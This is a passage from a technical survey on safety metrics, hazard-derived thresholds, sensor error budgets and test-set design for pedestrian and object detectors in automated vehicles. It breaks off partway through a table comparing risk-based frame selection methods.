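Here c is an object's criticality, w is its criticality times its severity, and the objects are ordered with the worst first. The formula implies that detected objects add nothing to the upper sum, since a perfect detector scores 1.

EPSM also scores how well the car has detected its own lane, and combines the two scores, giving more weight to the lower one. An object score of 0.04 and a lane score of 0.90 give 0.16, where an ordinary average would give 0.47. The tester then adjusts the combined score for how the two errors interact. The score falls further if the car has misjudged its lane and a missed object lies inside that wrongly detected lane. It rises slightly if the missed object is in the next lane and the car has located its own lane safely.

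Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated scenarios that end in a crash, using a statistical sensor model to generate the detections so that they could control the errors. In one scenario, the detector misses a car approaching from the left. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The test shows that the score responds to a dangerous miss, but it did not measure how often a trained network makes one.

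### Errors as braking and steering

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid severity weights by measuring an error in physical units. They ask how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of it. For an object at constant speed, the required braking is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a missed object, they report the hardest braking required at any moment while it remains undetected, the *maximum deceleration rate*. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for nothing, the *false speed reduction*. A third figure, the *lateral evasion acceleration*, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

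In their nuScenes example of a phantom, a tracking system reported a non-existent object some 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds, while the car was travelling at about 8 m/s. The braking required was gentle, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², so a metric calculated one frame at a time would show little wrong. Over the 19 seconds, however, the required braking added up to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, almost the car's entire speed.

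Accounting for how long errors last can reverse a comparison between systems. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have reduced speed by a total of 60,242 m/s, against 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had the lower total speed reduction.

Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical ones. The critical label is less convincing for the errors above the thresholds, because about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. They were counted because the filter that selects objects for scoring includes any object that the car could meet within five seconds if both accelerated and steered within set bounds,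 without considering lanes or kerbs. This filter let through 98% of the missed objects, while a stricter one based on a single predicted path let through 2%.

Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend using the metrics to find failures worth a closer look, not for certification, and point out that a filter that uses map data could replace theirs. A more direct method is to run a planner on the faulty output.

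### Filtering the pedestrians in a single image

The metric most relevant to the pedestrian detector in the running example doesn't require speeds. In his dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) sorts labelled pedestrians by distance and visibility. The foreground extends to 24 metres and the background from 24 to 48 metres, which he gives as the stopping distances from 30 and 50 km/h. His main figures are the miss rates for clearly visible people in each zone, averaged over nine confidence cut-offs at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. In a second version, he sets the cut-offs using only *ghost detections*, which are false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian. This leaves out badly fitting boxes around real people, which still warn the car that somebody is there.

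Feifel compared four versions of a detector on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street images. Their standard average miss rates were 10.9%, 10.6%, 9.6% and 8.8%. Their ghost-based figures for the foreground were, in the same order, 1.56%, 2.30%, 2.61% and 0.13%. The same version was best on both measures, but the order of the other three reversed. The validation images show only 416 clearly visible people in the foreground, so each missed person adds 0.24 percentage points to the miss rate at any single cut-off, and differences of this size depend on very few people.

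The zones depend on assumed values for friction, processing time and safety margin. With the values Feifel lists, his formula gives 22 and 45 metres rather than 24 and 48. The visibility filter has a larger effect, since it excludes 240 of the 656 foreground pedestrians in Cityscapes. Feifel argues that a person hidden behind a detected pedestrian is safe because the planner already allows for the one in front. This argument applies to crowds, but not to people hidden by parked vehicles.

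### Five metrics on one scene

The metrics disagree even on simple cases. Take the car from the opening example, driving at 50 km/h, and suppose that its detector makes four errors:

- It misses a child of eight who is standing in the lane 20 metres ahead, in plain view.
- It misses a parked car 80 metres ahead, which the car will pass at 3 metres, measured between their centres.
- It misses an adult of forty, 15 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, who is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s and is mostly hidden by a van.
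- It reports a phantom pedestrian in the lane 30 metres ahead, in one frame of a recording with two frames per second.

The table applies the published formulas to these errors, with the limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds for the object criticality model. Both pedestrians are outside EPSM's walking circle. The paper gives no separate rule for pedestrians there, so the table uses the rule for vehicles.

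| Metric | Child in lane | Parked car | Hidden adult | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues | Whole score falls, probably to 0 | Ordinary miss | Whole score may fall to 0 | Ordinary false alarm |
| Object criticality model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00, in precision only |
| EPSM object score | 0.50 | 0.99 × severity | 0.64 | No effect |
| Effort metrics | 6.1 m/s² of braking | 1.3 m/s² of braking | 8.9 m/s² of braking | 1.9 m/s of speed lost |
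| Feifel | Foreground miss | Not a pedestrian | Excluded as hidden | Ghost detection |

Most surprisingly, two metrics designed to discount harmless objects give the parked car almost full criticality, because in both a small passing distance is enough, however far ahead the object is. The same applies to every parked car along the street. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's experiments included only objects within 50 metres, which would exclude this car, but the formula has no such limit. Reducing the limit on passing distance from 20 metres to 5 still leaves a weight of 0.81. The effort metrics work better for the parked car, since the braking required is mild and the automated vehicle needs no steering to clear it.

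High criticality for parked cars also distorts the EPSM score when the detector finds them. If the child is the only object in the scene and the detector misses her, the object score is 0.50. If there are also ten parked cars like this one and the detector finds them all, the score rises to 0.72, which EPSM's scale describes as "good, low risk of bodywork damage", even though the child is in as much danger as before.

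### No agreed definition of a critical object

To decide which of these weights is right, testers would need reference labels showing which objects are critical. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, report that no standard labelling exists, mainly because nobody has standardised the definition of criticality. Their own dataset has 161,744 simulated frames and about 5.5 million objects, each with two labels. One marks an object as critical if three existing metrics all classify it that way. The other marks it as critical if the object could reach the car's path, given the object's speed and how sharply it can turn.

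They also propose a measure for pedestrians, who can turn more sharply than any vehicle. It assumes a fast walking speed of 2.8 m/s and checks whether the areas the pedestrian and the car could reach overlap. A pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance always counts as critical. In the invented scene, the measure would mark the child as critical, and very probably the hidden adult too.

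On the new dataset, time to collision identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical. The RSS distances used by the 2020 metric identified 28%. The new measure identified 45%, still less than half, and 96% of the pedestrians it marked were labelled critical. It has the best published F1 score of these measures, 0.57 against 0.39 for RSS, although its printed precision and recall give 0.61.

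Gamerdinger and colleagues got much better results with a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, trained on the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 across all road users, against 0.35 for the best existing metric. (The abstract gives 0.96 and an improvement of 275%, but the results table supports 0.94 and 164%.) They chose its decision threshold on the test data, so the result looks better than it would on new data.

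A larger problem is that the classifier can only learn the definition contained in its labels. One label comes from metrics that the paper itself describes as unsuitable for pedestrians. The other is based on much the same assumption as the new pedestrian measure, that people may walk in almost any direction, so the two will partly agree by design. Gamerdinger and colleagues defend the wide zones by arguing that marking too many people as critical is safer than marking too few. That is a reasonable policy for a safety test, but another team could choose narrower zones and get a different score for the same detector.

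## Deriving indicators and thresholds from hazards

A team making a safety argument for its detector can start from a specific hazard of its own car instead of a general definition of a critical object. The team then works out which perception errors could cause the hazard and how many of them the car can tolerate. This produces an indicator and a threshold, but both apply only to that car in its operational design domain (ODD).

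### From a hazard to a pass mark

The table follows one hazard down to the camera network in the running example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| Safety goal | The car avoids hitting pedestrians in its path |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one collision with an undetected pedestrian in 10 million km |
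| Requirement on perception | All channels together miss the pedestrian in at most 0.1% of encounters |
| Indicator for the camera network | Share of encounters in which the network does not find the pedestrian in time for the car to stop |
| Threshold | At most 5% |

An *acceptance criterion* is the limit that a measured value must meet for the remaining risk to count as acceptable. To turn it into a requirement on perception, the team needs to know how often the car depends on detecting a pedestrian. Suppose the criterion allows one collision caused by a perception failure per 10 million km, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian every 500 km. It then has 20,000 such encounters in 10 million km. If 19 in 20 undetected pedestrians get out of the way and the car hits the other one, perception may miss 20 pedestrians in those 20,000 encounters, or 0.1%.

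If at most 0.1% of pedestrians may go undetected by the whole system, and a second channel, such as a lidar with its own detector, misses 2%, the camera can be allowed to miss 5%, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. This multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently.

Most of these inputs come from outside the test of the network, and an error in any of them carries over to the threshold. If the car in fact has to brake for a pedestrian every 250 km, the camera may miss no more than 2.5% of these pedestrians.

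The threshold also refers to encounters, whereas testers usually score a detector on individual images. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian who is visible for three seconds appears in 30 images. A network that misses 5% of pedestrian appearances may miss every pedestrian for a moment, or it may never detect one pedestrian in twenty, which is far more dangerous.

### Integrity levels and acceptance criteria

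ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both start from hazards but lead to different kinds of target. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and by controllability (how easily the people involved can prevent the harm). The three ratings together give an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Functions with no effect on safety need only ordinary quality management.

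The software inherits the level of the safety goal, and this level determines which methods developers should use. Developers show that the program has certain properties, for example that it cannot divide by zero or follow an invalid pointer. The level does not set a failure rate for the software.

Integrity levels suit ordinary code, in which an error is a defect that somebody can find and remove. But even ASIL D, the strictest level, sets no limit on how many people a detector may miss. For functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, which the manufacturer can then divide among subsystems such as perception. A car with a pedestrian detector therefore needs both integrity levels for the software and hardware that run the network and an acceptable error rate for the network's detections.

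ISO 21448 leaves the threshold values to the manufacturer. ISO/TR 4804, a set of guidelines for automated driving, offers two principles for choosing them. The system should be demonstrably safer than an average human driver, and it should pose no unreasonable risk. To turn either principle into a number, somebody must decide which drivers, roads and collisions to compare, and what society and the courts will accept.

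### A safety contract for the detector

The 5% threshold makes sense only under certain conditions, such as a clean lens and a working second channel. A *safety contract* lists such conditions as assumptions about a component's inputs and surroundings, and states what the component guarantees while they hold. One component's guarantee can then support another's assumption. If a monitor is guaranteed to reject blurred images, the detector's contract can assume sharp ones, and the fusion software's contract can assume the detector's stated miss rate.

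Safety engineers have sketched a contract of this kind for a pedestrian detector that returns bounding boxes. They assume that developers know or can determine the quality of the camera signal, and that a fusion and monitoring component checks whether the detections are plausible over time and compares them with radar and lidar.

The guarantee takes more work to specify, because "detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague to test. The contract has to define "pedestrian" and set the maximum distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must find one. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives the example of restricting the detector to certain heights, starting at 50 centimetres to include children. Such a restriction makes the guarantee testable but may exclude somebody lying on the road. The manufacturer then has to make sure the car finds such people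 by other means, or show that it can avoid them without the detector.

No network can meet its guarantee every time, so the contract also needs a tolerable failure rate. The same engineers offer a sample criterion in which 95% of the detector's outputs must be both confident and correct (the remaining accuracy rate), and the residual errors must be spread equally across all scenarios. This is meant to make it sufficiently unlikely that the detector and the fusion component both miss the same pedestrian.

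Without the condition that errors be spread evenly across scenarios, a network could reach 95% by performing almost perfectly in daylight and very badly at night. Taken literally, however, a network that misses 5% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day would violate the condition, and the team could restore equality by making the daytime performance worse. A maximum error rate for each scenario would serve the same purpose without this side effect. The team would still have to choose the scenarios carefully, since a single "night" category could combine well-lit streets with unlit ones.

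Whether 95% is enough also depends on what the fusion component can catch. The other 5% can include correct detections with low confidence, so it is not a miss rate.

### Counting only errors that can cause the hazard

Many safety arguments do not connect their claims about the vehicle to their claims about the network. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite a template whose top-level sample claim is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. A sample claim at the bottom is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in the template connects the two numbers. Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, came closer to making such a connection. From the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing,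 they derived a requirement that the detector locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Salay and colleagues find this compelling as an illustration but want a general method.

Their method uses *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For example, the car may be waiting to turn left while its detector repeatedly misses an oncoming vehicle. The risk from one pattern is a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

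risk = P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error sequence)

The network mainly affects the second factor. Salay and colleagues split this factor by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain, low light or crowding. For each combination of scenario and condition, they collect test frames and calculate a *risk-aware performance metric*:

m = frames in which the output contains the hazardous error / all test frames for that scenario and condition

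(The printed definition counts the frames without the error, but the values they report are error rates.)

The result can differ greatly from recall. Suppose the scenario is a stopped car ahead, in a scene with ten other cars. A detector that finds the ten others but misses the stopped car has a recall of 91%, yet the frame counts as a failure. If it finds only the stopped car, its recall is 9% and the frame counts as a success. This pattern also ignores false alarms, so the team needs another pattern for braking without cause.

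Salay and colleagues analysed the stopped-car scenario for a lidar detector on the KITTI street recordings. The automated car travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames per second. They concluded from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames.

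| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate for the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Weighted by how often crowded scenes occur, the limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches, which Salay and colleagues express as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. This would still permit a crash about every 5,000 km, because they assume one such approach every 500 metres. The figure is deliberately cautious because it treats every sequence of 14 misses as a crash.

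It is also mostly a product of the small sample. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit because 67 frames are too few to estimate their miss rate precisely. At the measured miss rate of 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses would be about one in 10 million, roughly 20,000 times lower than the limit in the table. A team in this position should probably collect more crowded scenes before retraining the network.

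The calculation treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual-looking cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one in 10,000 stopped cars were like this, such cars would add about as much risk as the entire calculated limit allows.

The metric takes far more preparation than recall does. A team needs a hazard analysis, a model of the car's braking, and labelled frames for every combination of scenario and condition. It also needs to know how the tracker behaves and how often each scenario and condition occurs. When developers retrain the network, they can reuse much of this and only have to rerun the tests and recalculate the limits. A change elsewhere in the car can alter the limits even if the network stays the same. If the tracker dropped a car after three misses instead of nine, eight misses would be enough, and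 the limit for ordinary scenes would rise from about one approach in 87,000 to one in 34.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a worked example

ISO/PAS 8800 provides a framework for deriving indicators and thresholds but no general pass mark. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document does not cover hazard analysis, which remains a vehicle-level task. The public preview lists a subclause of about a page on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" and another on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An annex covers typical performance metrics for machine learning, but it is informative, so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

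In January 2025, the British Standards Institution published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the framework to a network that detects stop signs. It lists two rules that bear directly on KPIs. Each refined safety requirement must trace back to a system requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of insufficient performance, and each test case must have pass/fail criteria.

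His derivation starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which he gives no value. The team converts this into a probability of missing any single sign. It then considers how many frames the decision software needs to recognise a sign and how far away the car must start braking. This leads to three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
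- Where there is no stop sign, the network must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the sensible reading.)
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

As with pedestrians, a network can meet the first requirement of 95% while never detecting one stop sign in twenty, provided it finds the others in every frame. The car would then drive past those signs without stopping. The second requirement still allows about one false detection every ten seconds at ten frames per second, so later components have to filter out isolated false detections.

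Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This step is hard to defend, because a detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes the combined requirement but fails the original 95% requirement. Hawkins does say that the team must justify the 0.90 against all three requirements, partly by converting errors in the image into metres, but the use case does not include that calculation. Testing the three requirements separately would be safer.

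The network must also keep its score under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels Hawkins lists for these six features give 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible in practice. His dataset has about 52,000 images, or roughly 30 per combination if evenly spread, and those 30 would have to cover 43 classes of sign.

In the fog test, the selected network kept its mAP at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting in image-processing software, so the team would have to relate it to visibility on a real road before using it to restrict where the car drives. Hawkins also wants the network to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The team cannot establish this from an mAP of 0.90 without also testing human drivers on comparable images. If the network falls short, he suggests renegotiating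 the requirements, for example by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

ISO has changed its plan for a second part of the standard. On 3 March 2026, it received a proposal for a separate series, and on 16 March it abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, an earlier proposal to extend the existing specification. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the new proposal as a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, alongside a volume of definitions, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

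Registration is an early stage, and the second part is unlikely to contain thresholds for detectors. It covers general requirements for any AI technology and leaves details on machine learning to later parts. A team that needs examples may get more immediate help from a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, which ISO began on 2 June 2026.

### An error budget for two channels

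The target of 0.1% for the pedestrian example depended on the camera and the second channel failing independently. Fog can break that assumption. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in fog, where the camera misses 60% of pedestrians and the second channel misses 40%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 2%, and within each kind of weather they fail independently. For 100,000 encounters, this gives:

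| Conditions | Encounters | Camera misses | Second channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 480 |
| No fog | 98,000 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 47 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 527 |

The two channels miss the pedestrian together in about 0.53% of encounters, more than five times the target. In the earlier example, this would mean about five collisions in 10 million km instead of one. A team that tested each channel separately and looked only at the overall rates would have found nothing wrong, because each channel meets its threshold exactly.

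A second channel with a worse overall score could make the car safer. Suppose the team replaces the current second channel with one that misses 4% of pedestrians in all weather. The new channel's overall miss rate is twice as high, but it does not rise when the camera's does, so the joint miss rate falls to 0.2%.

The team could also remove fog from the ODD. The joint rate would then be about 0.05%, well within the target, provided the car can recognise fog and either stay out of it or stop safely. This figure assumes that the channels share no other weakness. If both have trouble with people in dark, bulky clothing, for example, the true rate will be higher. To check for shared weaknesses, the team has to run both channels on the same encounters and count how often they fail together.

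### Choosing a KPI

A KPI for a safety argument should first be tied to a hazard, so that the team can explain how a change in its value alters the risk of a particular kind of collision. The 80-metre distance in the stop-sign example meets this criterion because it comes from the car's stopping distance. An mAP of 0.90 meets it only once the team has connected that value to the three original requirements.

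The team must also be able to measure the KPI with data it has or can collect. Collisions per 10 million km are most directly linked to the hazard, but nobody can measure them before the car is on the road. The camera's miss rate in fog is more practical, but a representative set of 1,000 encounters would contain only about 20 in fog, so the team would have to deliberately record more fog encounters.

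Next, the KPI has to respond to the failure in question. Fraunhofer warns that a single average over the whole test set reveals little or nothing about a network's weak points, and the overall miss rates in the fog example show why. Intersection over union (IoU) can also hide failures. Suppose the label around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, and two predicted boxes have the same height as the label. One is 32 pixels wide and lies inside the label, while the other is 50 pixels wide and contains all of it. Both have an IoU of 0.8, but the narrow box leaves part of the person outside, which matters if the planner uses its edge to decide how much room to leave. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, tied their metric for badly placed pedestrian boxes to the safety goal. As a result, they added a conservative processing step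 after the one that removes duplicate boxes. A step that slightly enlarged every box could lower the average IoU and still make the car safer.

Finally, it should be hard to improve the KPI without improving safety. If developers halve the camera's misses outside fog, its overall miss rate drops from 5% to 3.1%, but the joint misses only fall from 527 to 503. If they halve its misses in fog instead, the overall rate only drops to 4.4%, but the joint misses fall to 287. A team with a target for the overall rate would choose the first improvement. A target for the miss rate in fog would favour the second, but developers could still meet it by lowering the confidence cut-off until the car brakes for shadows. The miss rate therefore needs a fixed cut-off and a limit on false alarms. The team can derive this limit in the same way, from the hazard of braking without cause.

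## Building a test set for the intended operating conditions

A target for the miss rate in fog is of little use if the test set contains few images of fog. A team therefore has to decide which conditions its images should cover before collecting them. It describes the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of dimensions with values, combines the values into situations, and sets an image quota for each situation. It then collects or selects the images, labels them, and checks and freezes the test set, so that every later version of the detector is tested on the same images.

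### From an ODD to a million situations

For the pedestrian detector, the description might look like this:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, rain, fog |
| Sun | High or hidden, low ahead, low behind, low to the side |
| Road surface | Dry, damp, wet, puddles |
| Street | Straight road, junction, crossing, bus stop |
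| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person carrying something large |
| Posture | Standing, walking, running, crouching or lying |
| Distance | Up to 15 m, 15–30 m, 30–50 m, over 50 m |
| Visible part | All, most, about half, less |
| People in view | 1, 2–4, 5–10, more |

A *situation* is one combination of these values. Ten dimensions with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 situations. Labelling alone would take more than 17,000 hours, at one image per situation and one minute per image. Some combinations are impossible, such as a low sun at night. *ComOpT* (2021), which presents a test tool for driving systems, adds constraints to exclude them, but the list remains far too long to test in full.

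The list is also incomplete. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. They recommend recording in many different real conditions, rather than on a test track or in a simulator, so that the images also contain details nobody thought to specify, such as a reflection in a shop window.

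### Covering every pair of values

Since nobody can test all the combinations, testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, which requires every pair of values from two different dimensions to occur at least once. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs of dimensions, each with 16 pairs of values, which gives 720 pairs to cover. One image covers 45 of them, so the test set needs at least 16 images. The true minimum is higher because some pairs inevitably repeat, but a few dozen images are enough in practice.

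*A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) gives an example with four speeds for the car, and three starting positions and four speeds for a pedestrian. There are 48 possible combinations, but 16 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The other 32 combinations remain untested, so the fastest car, for example, is tested with the slowest pedestrian from only one of the three starting positions.

The gap is much larger with ten dimensions, which have 7,680 combinations of three values. Each image covers 120 of these, so 30 images cover fewer than half. A detector that fails only when a child, dusk and rain occur together could pass a complete pairwise test. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges that such faults can go undetected, but cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than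 90% of software failures.

Those studies looked at conventional software, and their result may not carry over to trained networks. In *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, Bernhard (2024) tried pairwise testing on a simulated car that brakes when its camera network finds a pedestrian. In eight traffic scenarios, he varied rain, fog, the sun's position, and the pedestrian's appearance, movement, speed and starting point. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision, with a deduction for false alarms, fell to 0.1 seconds or less. He counted 8,102 pairs of values, and 986 runs covered them all.

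Each method had 1,000 runs per scenario. The pairwise plan found 9 failures in total. Random selection found 13, even though it covered only about 79% of the pairs. Four search methods that used earlier results to choose the next run found between 193 and 339.

Some failures occurred only when several conditions were combined. In one scenario, the network missed slow pedestrians in thick fog if they had one of three body models and were stumbling or crouching. Others occurred when the sun was less than about one degree above the horizon, too low to light the pedestrian but too high for the simulator to switch on the street lamps. The pairwise plan changed the sun's height in steps of ten degrees, so it could only test the edge of this range.

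Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in an existing test set, although it reveals only gaps in conditions that someone has listed. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a version called k-projection coverage, which uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, applied it to pairs of labels in railway images used to test a network that marks the track. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%, though they note that a single image is enough to cover a pair. The set contained no fog, which was not among the labels. When they added artificial fog to every image, the mean IoU fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

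A combined score can hide even a gap in a condition that is on the list. *WM-Cov* (2026), which deals with simulated driving scenarios, defines one as

coverage = α × (weighted average share of values present) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs present)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose a team applies this to the ten dimensions above, with equal weights and α = 0.5, and its test set has no fog at all. It has 97.5% of the values and 95% of the pairs, so its score is still 96%. A list of the missing values and pairs would be more helpful than the score.

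### Quotas, collection and labels

A car that records continuously collects mostly ordinary scenes, with little fog and perhaps no wheelchair user in fog. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event can affect safety as much as a frequent one if its consequences are worse. The team should therefore give dangerous situations larger quotas than their frequency would justify, sizing each quota by how precisely it needs to know the miss rate in that situation. It cannot set separate quotas for a million situations, so it has to merge most of them and keep separate only those that matter in its hazard analysis, such as children half hidden by parked cars at dusk.

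After this, the plain average over the test set no longer measures performance in ordinary driving. Suppose half of the labelled pedestrians appear at night, and the detector misses 12% of people at night and 4% by day. The plain average is 8%. If only a fifth of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the expected miss rate is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4%, or 5.6%. The weights 0.2 and 0.8 come from the *operational profile*, which describes how often each situation occurs in actual driving. The team has to estimate this profile separately.

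The test images should be taken with the same camera, mounting position and image processing that the car will use. A different camera changes the pixels even if the street is the same. Abrecht and colleagues call this a domain mismatch and warn that a test set with one cannot accurately estimate performance on the road. Images from another camera may still be useful as a separate robustness test.

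Label errors can make the measured miss rate too low or too high. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the images and the detector misses 20 of them, a true miss rate of 2%. If the annotators overlooked 15 of the same 20 people, the measured rate is 5 out of 985, or 0.5%. If they instead labelled 10 shop-window dummies as people, and the detector correctly ignored these, the measured rate is 30 out of 1,010, or 3%. The first error is more worrying because it makes the detector look safer than it is. It is also quite likely, since a person in a dark doorway is hard for both annotators and networks to detect.

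Abrecht and colleagues think perfect labelling is impossible, partly because people have to write the labelling rules. Labels from other sensors or from algorithms have the same problem. A team can catch some errors by comparing the labels with lidar data, or with earlier and later frames in which a person is easier to see. The team should also check the situation tags, because an image with the wrong tag counts towards the wrong quota.

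### Keeping the test separate from the training

A test set *leaks* if the developers have, in effect, already seen part of it or used it in training. The detector then scores better on the test than it would on new data.

The simplest leak between training and test data comes from neighbouring video frames, which are almost identical. If a team shuffles all its frames and holds back a fifth for testing, 96% of the test frames will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. Assigning whole drives, rather than single frames, to either training or testing prevents this.

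Separate drives may still pass the same crossing, with the same signs and parked cars. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this overlap by assigning each city to just one part of the data, so no city appears in both training and test images. For a car that will serve only one city, the team could split the data by district instead.

Repeatedly tuning a model against a test set leaks information about that set, even if its images never enter the training set. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on 1,000 pedestrians, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. If the versions' errors are independent, chance alone will give the best version a measured miss rate of about 3.7%. If the team picks this version and reports its score, it underestimates the miss rate by about a quarter. Abrecht and colleagues cite research in which such leakage could make the reported performance unreliable,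 though it did not necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model.

To avoid tuning the network to the test set, developers should tune on a separate validation set, while somebody outside the team keeps the final test set and runs it only for release decisions. Each score still reveals a little about the test set, so the number of runs needs a limit and the set eventually needs replacing.

Freezing the test set means fixing the images, labels, situation tags and scoring rules together. A frozen test set can become outdated as streets change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many datasets because nobody foresaw them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. When a team adds such cases, it should issue a new version of the test set and run the old detector on it as well, so that it can tell whether a change in the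 score comes from the detector or from the test.

### Selecting frames by risk

A team may have time to label and examine only a small part of its recordings. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol called *Risk-Informed Slice Coverage* (RISC) for choosing that part. A slice is a set of frames that share a condition, such as night. Hüger asked a language model to suggest slices for pedestrian detection in German cities, then cut the list by hand to six that he could recognise from simple signals, such as image brightness or the height of a predicted box.

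Each slice receives a weight:

wᵢ ∝ severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × overrelianceᵢ / detectabilityᵢ

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the network should cope with it. Overreliance is the danger that a good average score leads people to trust the network too much. The risk score of a frame x is

r(x) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ(x) + λ u(x)

where zᵢ is 1 if the frame belongs to slice i and 0 otherwise. The optional term u can add evidence of uncertainty or poor image quality, with λ as its weight. For example, a frame with a small pedestrian, a crowd and a possible occlusion scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46. The tester ranks all the frames and takes the highest until the budget runs out.

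Hüger tried this on 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, with test sets limited to 200 frames. He compared three test sets: one chosen at random, one chosen by a simple hand-written rule for obvious difficulties, and one made up of the 200 frames with the highest risk scores. He ran the same small detector, YOLOv8n, on all three. The table gives each slice's share of frames, with its weight in brackets, followed by the results.

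| | All 1,000 frames | Random | Hand-written rule | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle (0.23) | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light (0.19) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrians (0.15) | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Glare (0.11) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Dense crowd (0.08) | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
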